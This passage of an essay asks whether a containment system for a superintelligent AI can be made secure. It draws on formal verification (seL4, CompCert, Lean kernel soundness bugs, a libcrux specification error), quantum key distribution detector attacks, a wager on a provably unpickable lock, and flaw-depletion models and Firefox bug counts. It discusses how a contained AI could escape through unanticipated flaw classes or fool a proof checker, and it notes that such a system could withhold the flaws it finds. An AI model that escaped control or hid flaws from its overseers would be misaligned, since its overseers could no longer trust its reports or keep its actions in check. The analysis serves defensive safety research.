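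The programme went on to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly without a pilot. The engineers used seL4 to isolate unverified software, such as the camera's, from the flight controls. This time the attackers began with full control of the part of the computer that ran the camera. They could damage that part, but they couldn't get out of it or disturb the flight. In a later test, the attack ran while the helicopter was in the air.

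This is close to containment, since it puts a hostile program inside a box and tests whether it can get out. The evidence is limited, because expert humans tried for a limited time, and professionals had played KataGo for years without finding the ring attack. Unlike KataGo, though, the barrier the testers faced had a proof, which covered even software attacks that none of them thought of. The proof didn't cover radio jamming or physical tampering.

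### Bugs next to the verified code

Compilers offer a fairer comparison, because people have tested verified and ordinary ones in the same way. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr, 2011) describes Csmith, a program that generates random C programs. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and ran the compiled versions. If two versions gave different answers, at least one compiler had made a mistake. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested produced wrong code at some point.

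Yang and colleagues tested several C compilers, including CompCert, whose central part has been proved to preserve the meaning of the program. They found mistakes in the unverified part of CompCert that first reads the C code. They also found an error in its formal description of the PowerPC processor, which left out the fact that certain instructions have only 16 bits for a number. As a result, the compiler sometimes produced numbers that didn't fit, which the next tool in the chain detected. But they never found in CompCert the optimisation errors that turned up in all the other compilers. They used about six years of processor time to look for wrong code from CompCert's newest version and found none.

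Pedro Fonseca and colleagues (2017) did something similar for distributed systems, in which several computers keep a shared record consistent even if some of them fail. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, they examined three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs:

| Where the bug lay | Number |
|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the system to the network, files and operating system | 11 |
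| The specification | 3 |
| The verification tools | 2 |
| The verified protocols | 0 |

Several of the bugs could crash a server or give users wrong results. In Chapar, for instance, the proof assumed that the network never delivers the same message twice. But the system used a standard internet protocol that doesn't prevent duplicates, which could break the consistency the proof was supposed to guarantee.

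The same pattern appears in lean-zip, a recent file compression program that ten AI agents built and verified in Lean, the language OpenAI used for its mathematical proofs. One of its main theorems states that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. A program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, so lean-zip has others too. Kiran Gopinathan's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes an attack on lean-zip by another AI agent, which didn't know the program had been verified. The agent ran the program on more than 105 million inputs in about 19 hours and found no memory errors in the verified code.

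It did find two bugs elsewhere. One was in the part that opens archives, which nobody had verified. It believed whatever size a file claimed to have, so a 156-byte file could make the program ask for more memory than the computer had, and crash. The other was in the runtime, a layer of ordinary C++ code that every Lean program depends on. To store $n$ bytes, the runtime adds 24 to $n$ and requests that much memory. But the sum has to fit in 64 bits, so it starts again from zero after $2^{64} - 1$. If a file claims the largest possible size,

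$$24 + (2^{64} - 1) \equiv 23 \pmod{2^{64}}.$$

The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and tries to read a vast amount of data into them, overwriting whatever comes next.

The record is more encouraging than Dickson's argument might suggest, because testers found few or no errors in code that a proof covered. But they mostly found the uncovered parts by chance or by general searching, whereas a hostile superintelligence would have strong reason to start with them.

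### Proofs that should have failed

Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme lets people use an untrusted AI because a small checker examines its proofs. In 2026 people found several ways to get a false proof past Lean. Release notes from Lean (2026) describe a flaw in its kernel, the part that accepts or rejects proofs. Patrick Hulin found the flaw in July with help from the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program could use it to make the kernel accept any theorem, but only if the program ran in the same process as the kernel. People who followed Lean's advice to check possibly dishonest proofs with a separate tool called comparator were safe.

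A worse bug surfaced within a week. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published what looked like a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. The conjecture is that you always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean accepted the disproof only because its kernel had failed to check part of a definition. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of a contradiction on 28 July, and the developers had a fix an hour after his report.

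This flaw also got past comparator. An independent checker, nanoda, didn't share it, but according to Lean's notes, nanoda had recently had a different bug, and Kumar had shown how a single proof could exploit the two together. A second checker protects well against accidents, since two programs rarely make the same mistake by chance, but it protects against somebody who designs a proof to fool both only as long as at least one has no usable flaw.

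In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a trick that didn't need a faulty kernel. Lean has a function that cuts a piece out of a text. Given a position far beyond the end of the text, the function's logical definition returned an empty text, but its compiled version returned the whole text. Lean could therefore prove from the definition that the piece was empty and from the compiled version that it wasn't. Anything follows from a contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean recorded that this "proof" relied on the compiler, so a careful reader could have seen that something was wrong.

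These flaws show that a checker can be the weakest part of a system when the author of the proof is hostile, and that AI is already good at finding such flaws. They don't make the scheme unworkable, since the developers fixed them quickly and a smaller checker, such as Metamath's 300 lines, has less code that could contain a mistake.

### The right code and the wrong specification

A specification can also be wrong when the program is right. In February 2026 the security company Symbolic Software examined libcrux, a cryptographic library whose makers, CE Labs, had written that nobody had found bugs in its verified code. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) gives one side of a bitter dispute, but the arithmetic is easy to check.

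One of the functions takes a whole number $x$ of $d$ bits, multiplies it by $3329/2^d$ and rounds to the nearest whole number. To round correctly, it should add half of $2^d$ before dividing and dropping the remainder. The specification added 1,664 instead, a number that belongs in the function above it:

$$\text{correct: } \left\lfloor \frac{3329x + 2^{d-1}}{2^d} \right\rfloor \qquad\qquad \text{specified: } \left\lfloor \frac{3329x + 1664}{2^d} \right\rfloor$$

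For $x = 0$ and $d = 1$, the correct answer is 0, but the specification gives $1664/2 = 832$. The actual program used the correct formula. An attempt to prove that the program met this specification would have failed and revealed the error, but according to Symbolic Software, the project's settings made the verifier accept that proof without checking it. The same settings made it accept a claim that certain 12-bit numbers, which can be as large as 4,095, are never greater than 1. The documentation listed the module containing that claim as fully verified.

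This is a risk for anyone who has to rely on a label saying "verified", even though it isn't a limit of mathematics and a project that ran all its checks would have avoided it. A former cryptographer commenting on Goldhaber and Omohundro's post said that published security proofs often turn out to be wrong, or to use the wrong definition of security, even after decades of research into how to write them.

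AI is making proofs take much less work than they did for seL4. Tegmark (2025), in a talk also called *Provably Safe AI*, reported that AI models could write verified programs for 82 percent of tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, and 27 percent in Lean. That should let proofs cover more of the code around a system's core, where Fonseca and colleagues found most of their bugs. But as *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* (2025) points out, wider coverage doesn't show whether the specification matches the world.

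### Quantum keys and real detectors

A one-time pad needs a long secret key, and quantum key distribution is a way to create one between two people who are far apart. The sender transmits single particles of light, each prepared in one of two settings chosen at random, and the receiver measures each in a randomly chosen setting. They later keep only the cases where their settings matched. An eavesdropper who measures a particle and sends on a replacement doesn't know the setting, and picks the wrong one half the time. The receiver then gets a random result, which is wrong half the time. So the eavesdropper causes errors in

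$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{4}$$

of the cases they keep. If the two people compare 20 of those results, the chance that they see no errors is $0.75^{20}$, or about 0.3 percent. Physicists have proved security against much cleverer eavesdropping too. The proofs rely on quantum mechanics, which no amount of intelligence can get around.

But the security proofs for quantum key distribution also assumed an ideal detector. In 2010 Lars Lydersen and colleagues showed that bright light could stop the detectors in two commercial systems from responding to single photons and let an eavesdropper control what they reported. The eavesdropper could then learn the whole key without causing the errors that were supposed to reveal the eavesdropping. The attack worked because the real detectors differed from the one in the proofs, not because quantum mechanics was wrong.

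Manufacturers worked on countermeasures, and in 2012 Hoi-Kwong Lo, Marcos Curty and Bing Qi proposed a different arrangement. Its security proof makes no assumptions about the detectors, so it holds even if an eavesdropper operates them, though it still requires the light sources to behave as described. This is more robust than repairing the detectors one attack at a time because it removes a whole class of assumptions, but the designers could only do it once they knew which assumption to remove.

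### A wager on an unpickable lock

Goldhaber and Omohundro's post lists fourteen projects that could advance provable safety, the eighth of which is a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds called this a "beautifully compact crux for the overall approach", since a lock is small, has no software and has to keep out an opponent. He predicted that nobody would attempt the project, or that it would fail in design, in manufacture or when somebody picked the lock, and he offered to bet on it.

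Omohundro said that he wasn't into betting, and that he was recommending the projects rather than predicting them. Goldhaber, who had posted the list and is also a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, accepted. They agreed on these outcomes:

| Deadline | What has happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | There is no formally verified design, or its proof doesn't rule out mechanical picking, or fewer than three matching locks exist | Hatfield-Dodds wins |
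| End of 2027 | Experts have made credible attempts to pick the lock, and all have failed | Goldhaber wins |
| End of 2027 | Somebody has picked it | Hatfield-Dodds wins |
| End of 2027 | Nobody has made a credible attempt, or it is unclear whether anyone really produced the locks | Each gives half the stake to an agreed charity |

The design has to allow at least a thousand different keys. The attackers see the design in advance, as Shannon assumed that the enemy knows how a cipher works. Hatfield-Dodds asked for three locks partly so that the contest could go on if somebody bent a part in the first one. If the two men disagree about the result, a member of the team that runs the forum will decide, probably by asking the rest of the team to vote.

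Defining what counts as picking was harder. One commenter asked about a custom device that opens the lock by a mechanical trick no locksmith has thought of. They assumed that it should count, but that a robot arm taking the key out of Hatfield-Dodds's pocket shouldn't. Another asked about an electronic key that uses pressure sensors to find the right shape. A third thought it was pointless to settle the definition before making the bet, because any definition would have holes nobody had anticipated, and finding a good one was a large part of the problem. The bettors left the arbiter to judge whether the eventual proof uses an adequate definition.

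That is a sensible way to run a bet, but a containment system has no arbiter. If a superintelligence gets out by a method the specification didn't count as an escape, nobody can rule afterwards that it should have counted.

The bet did go ahead, with $1,000 of Goldhaber's money against $10,000 of Hatfield-Dodds's. If we ignore the charity outcome, Goldhaber breaks even when his chance $p$ of winning satisfies

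$$10{,}000\,p = 1{,}000\,(1 - p),$$

which gives $p = 1/11$, or about 9 percent. He later wrote that his own estimate had fallen below 10 percent. He had expected at least one relevant project to start within six months, and none had. He didn't concede, because he was unsure how much AI might speed up the work.

The first deadline is the end of 2026, and Hatfield-Dodds looks set to win. Nobody seems to have published a verified design, and neither man appears to have announced a result. Vedhathiri's *The Unpickable Lock* (April 2026) describes a lock that moves its whole mechanism out of reach of tools when the key turns. It seems to rest on engineering rather than a formal proof, so it wouldn't meet the terms.

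If Goldhaber loses this way, it will be because nobody did the work, and we will learn very little about whether a lock with a proof would keep out an expert. Nobody has yet offered experts such a lock to pick. A few thousand dollars is a small incentive for a project that would need both mechanical engineers and specialists in proof. ARIA might have paid for something similar, but it dropped its planned call for physical projects.

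## Whether the flaws in a real defence run out

Most locks, programs and machines have never been proved secure, and a containment system might have to do without a proof too. It could still be unbeatable if it had a finite number of flaws and its makers found and repaired every one, because a superintelligence would then have nothing left to exploit. In April 2026 Bobby Holley, chief technology officer for the Firefox web browser, made a similar claim about Firefox. He called its defects "finite" and said that defenders can "finally find them all", according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*.

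### More effort on both sides

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines who gains when attackers and defenders both invest more. One of its models concerns vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could use to break into a system. The attacker wants to find ones that the defender hasn't found and repaired.

Suppose a system has $N$ flaws. The attacker finds $A$ of them and the defender finds and repairs $D$, with neither search influencing the other. The defender has then closed a share $D/N$ of whatever the attacker finds, so the expected number of flaws the attacker can still use is

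$$E = A \times \frac{N - D}{N}.$$

With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the model gives these results:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use, on average |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

At low levels of effort, the two sides mostly find different flaws, so more searching helps the attacker. At higher levels, the defender has already repaired most of the flaws the attacker finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern OD-scaling, for offensive-then-defensive. They compare it to building a wall along a border. An enemy can walk round a wall that covers half the border, so a complete wall gives far more than twice the protection.

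The pattern depends on the number of places to attack being limited. Garfinkel and Dafoe contrast it with missile defence, where each new missile is a new threat. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and stops it 90 percent of the time. On average, one missile gets through if the enemy fires 10, and 100 get through if it fires 1,000, even though the ship fires a hundred times as many interceptors. A repaired flaw, by contrast, stays closed no matter how many attackers look for it.

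The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws and that each unit of effort finds as many flaws as the last until none are left. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that the pattern holds under reasonable changes to their assumptions, including diminishing returns. They also find that the defender does better if both sides tend to discover the same flaws, as might happen with similar automated tools.

But the model gives an average, and a single flaw can make containment fail. If flaws get harder to find as they become rarer, the defender may get close to zero flaws without ever finding them all. We therefore also need to know how likely the defender is to have missed none.

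### A hundred flaws

Suppose a containment system starts with 100 flaws, and its designers find and repair each one with probability $q$. If they miss flaws independently of each other, the chance that at least one remains is

$$1 - q^{100}.$$

With $q = 0.99$, the chance of escape is about 63 percent. The designers have probably repaired all but one or two flaws, but an attacker who can find what they missed will more likely than not get out. With $q = 0.9999$, the chance falls to about 1 percent.

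This improvement may not take much more work. If one complete search finds each flaw with probability 0.9, two searches miss it with probability $0.1^2 = 0.01$ and four miss it with probability $0.1^4 = 0.0001$. So the designers could get from 63 percent to 1 percent by searching four times instead of twice.

However, this works only if the flaws that one search misses are as easy as any others for the next search to find. In practice, the flaws that survive tend to be harder to find, and some may belong to a class that none of the searches can recognise. Before researchers announced Spectre in 2018, for example, few people checking a program for flaws would have considered what a processor's wrong predictions revealed about the program.

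Suppose 3 of the 100 flaws are of a kind the designers have never thought of. They can search as often as they like and repair the other 97, but the chance that at least one flaw remains is still 100 percent. If they don't know whether such a class exists and think there is a 5 percent chance that it does, their overall risk is about

$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.01 \approx 0.06.$$

More searching of the same kind cannot bring this below 5 percent. A superintelligence might recognise the unknown class, just as a modern engineer would understand the air conditioner that would have baffled people in the 11th century. Garfinkel and Dafoe's point about overlapping discoveries does not help here, because it depends on the attacker finding what the defender finds.

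The designers could estimate how many flaws are left by comparing two separate searches. Suppose one finds 60 flaws, the other finds 50, and 30 of these are the same. The second search found half of the flaws that the first one found, so it probably finds about half of all flaws, which puts the total at about 100. Together the searches have found $60 + 50 - 30 = 80$, so about 20 remain. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. But if the system also had 25 flaws that neither search could recognise, the estimate would still be 20, when about 45 actually remained.

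### When developers keep adding code

So far the number of flaws has been fixed, but most software changes all the time. Suppose a program has $F$ flaws, and each month its developers repair a share $r$ of them and then add $a$ new ones in new code. The number at the end of the month is

$$F' = (1 - r)F + a.$$

If developers start with 100 flaws, repair 20 percent a month and add 10, the number falls to 90, then 82, and eventually levels off at 50, where they repair ten flaws a month and add ten. In general it levels off at $a/r$, where $a$ is the number of flaws added each month and $r$ is the fraction repaired, so repairing 40 percent a month would bring it down to 25. It never reaches zero as long as the developers keep adding flaws.

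Developers can do better by searching new code before anyone uses it. But at ten new flaws a month, they have to catch 120 a year. If they catch each one with probability 0.99, the chance that at least one gets through that year is $1 - 0.99^{120}$, or about 70 percent. With probability 0.9999, the chance falls to just over 1 percent, but the risk recurs every year.

Unlike the makers of a browser, the designers of a containment system can stop changing it. A small gate that does one job could stay the same for years, apart from repairs, and is also the easiest kind of system to verify formally. The AI inside would presumably keep changing, but that wouldn't add flaws to the gate.

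### Early studies of whether flaws run out

If people are using up a fixed supply of flaws, they should find fewer as time goes on. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, the computer security specialist Eric Rescorla looked for such a decline in 2004, using a US government index of known vulnerabilities. He tracked one version of each of four operating systems from its release: Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. The index listed between 39 and 111 flaws for each version. No version showed a clear decline in the number of flaws found over time.

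Rescorla also grouped flaws from many programs by the year they first appeared. Of the four years he studied, only 1999 showed a clear decline in the rate of discovery. When he combined all 1,391 usable flaws, which he knew would exaggerate any decline, the best-fitting curve implied that half would still be undiscovered after about 2.8 years. The most serious flaws seemed to run out slightly more slowly than the rest. He concluded that he couldn't rule out that the supply wasn't shrinking.

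The paper started an argument on security mailing lists. Whelan (2004), in *Paper announcement*, compared Rescorla's reasoning to that of a sailor on a sinking ship who bails for a while, sees that the water is no lower, and goes to trim the sails. The comparison works well for software that keeps gaining new flaws, because repairs can be useful even if the total doesn't fall. But it doesn't quite answer Rescorla, who had studied unchanging versions of software so that new code wouldn't affect the result.

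Another critic questioned Rescorla's assumption that people find flaws in random order, saying he had learned from long experience that others were likely to find the same bugs he did. Rescorla replied that the question was open and hadn't been studied enough. If the critic was right, each repair helps defenders more, because it is more likely to close a flaw that an attacker would have found.

Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter thought Rescorla's data were too poor to settle the matter, partly because the index didn't reliably record when a flaw had entered the code. For *Milk or Wine* (2006), they therefore studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long put security first, and dated each flaw by going through old versions of the code by hand. They found 140 vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years, 87 of which had been in the code since before that period began.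 By following only these 87, they could check whether the supply of old flaws was running out without counting flaws added by new code.

Reports of the old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. A statistical model estimated that the expected rate fell from about one report every 20 days at the start to one every 42 days at the end, and that people had found 67.6 percent of the old flaws. By that estimate, there were originally about 129, and about 42 remained after more than seven years of searching by a team that cared about security.

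In a note added to his earlier paper, *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), Ozment tells readers to use the 2006 results instead, because depletion began later and went more slowly than he had estimated from fewer data.

Neither Rescorla nor Ozment and Schechter could measure how hard people were looking. Reports of flaws might fall because few remain or because researchers have lost interest. They might stay level because researchers are improving as fast as flaws are getting harder to find. Estimates of how many flaws remain are based on those already found, so they can't include kinds of flaw that nobody knows about.

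Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the study to 263 vulnerabilities from 22 years of OpenBSD and 1,630 from nine years of Firefox. In both programs, the number of known flaws per million lines of code generally fell over time. But the rate in newly written code fluctuated without steadily improving, so the gains came from repairing old code rather than writing safer new code.

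Half of the Firefox flaws lasted more than 308 days before Mozilla released a fix, and a tenth lasted more than about four years. Shi and colleagues warn that the newest versions look safer than they are because people haven't had time to find all their flaws.

### Firefox in 2026

AI has since made it much easier to search for flaws. In early 2026 Anthropic used its model Claude Opus 4.6 to look for them in open-source software. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) reports that the model found more than 500 previously unknown flaws across various projects. Over two weeks, Anthropic sent 112 reports to Mozilla, which makes Firefox. Mozilla fixed more than 100 bugs that Claude had found, 22 of them security flaws.

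Mozilla then tried an early version of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Mozilla's announcement that Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 vulnerabilities found in this first evaluation, more than twelve times as many as Opus 4.6 had found.

Some reporters suspected that most of the 271 were minor. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* pointed out that the official list of security fixes had just over 40 entries and credited only three to Claude. But one entry can cover many bugs. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla rated 180 of the bugs high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. These ratings are better evidence of severity than the number of entries, though Mozilla was working with the model's maker.

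Repairs are also stronger evidence of flaws than reports, because a count of repairs leaves out claims that Mozilla's developers rejected. Willison (2026), in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, quotes Mozilla's engineers on how bad AI-generated bug reports had been a few months earlier. Anybody could easily get a model to claim that it had found a problem, and developers then had to spend a long time working out that the claim was wrong. A count of raw reports at that time would have been a poor measure of how many flaws Firefox had. The engineers say the situation has since changed dramatically.

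However, a count of repairs doesn't show how many flaws are left. Firefox 150 didn't fix them all, since Mozilla shipped further fixes from this work in versions 150.0.1 and 150.0.2. An attacker can also still use a repaired flaw against someone who hasn't updated. Shi and colleagues distinguish the day developers publish a repair from the day each user installs it, which can be much later. The probability $q$ in the example above therefore has to account for installation.

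The age of the flaws also points to a limitation of the earlier studies. One had been in Firefox for 15 years, and another had gone unnoticed through 20 years of ordinary use, testing and expert attention. The older one was there throughout the period that Shi and colleagues examined, but they couldn't count it because nobody had reported it.

### What a large haul says about the remainder

Holley is right that the defects are finite if he means one fixed version of Firefox, because a finite program can contain only a finite number of mistakes. Whether defenders can find them all is harder to say. The 271 flaws Mythos found don't settle it, since they could be nearly all of the flaws or a small fraction. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a large number of discoveries can occur on either side of the peak.

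Opus 4.6 found only 22 of the 293 security flaws that the two searches led Mozilla to repair, and Mythos found the rest in a later search. The searches may have differed in how much code they covered and how long they ran, so we can't credit the whole difference to Mythos being the better model. But anyone who had taken the end of the first search as a sign that Firefox was nearly clean would still have been badly wrong.

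The kinds of flaw are more encouraging for the defender. AInauten's *Mozilla says it patched 271 Firefox vulnerabilities thanks to Anthropic's Claude Mythos* quotes Mozilla as saying it has found no category of vulnerability that people can find and Mythos can't. The reverse also seems to hold, since Mozilla told SecurityWeek that an elite human researcher could have found all 271. OODA Loop's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* presents this as an answer to people who expect AI to reveal new classes of flaw. If stronger models keep finding only familiar kinds of flaw, it becomes more plausible that no unknown kinds exist.

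I think this evidence is still limited. Mozilla's developers had to understand each flaw to repair it, so their count could hardly include flaws that no human can recognise. People could also still check Mythos, but they may not be able to check a superintelligence.

Defenders can search first, an advantage that the equal-effort table leaves out. Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing. This restriction matters because attackers can use the same abilities, and the UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos can carry out a multi-stage network attack on its own. With ten flaws in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, an attacker who finds two can use an average of 1.6 of them if the defender has also found two, but only 0.4 if the defender has already found eight.

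The defenders' advantage is smaller when the attacker is the most capable system in existence, because they have to search with weaker tools or ask the system they are trying to contain to look for flaws. People can check the flaws it reports, but it could withhold others without anyone knowing, as the provability oracle could.

Better evidence that flaws are running out would come from stronger and stronger models searching the same unchanged version of a program, with each finding fewer flaws than the last. Holley's claim would look much stronger if a model well beyond Mythos searched Firefox 150 and found only a handful. Finding another thousand would show that the 271 already found were an early part of a total that was still growing as models improved.
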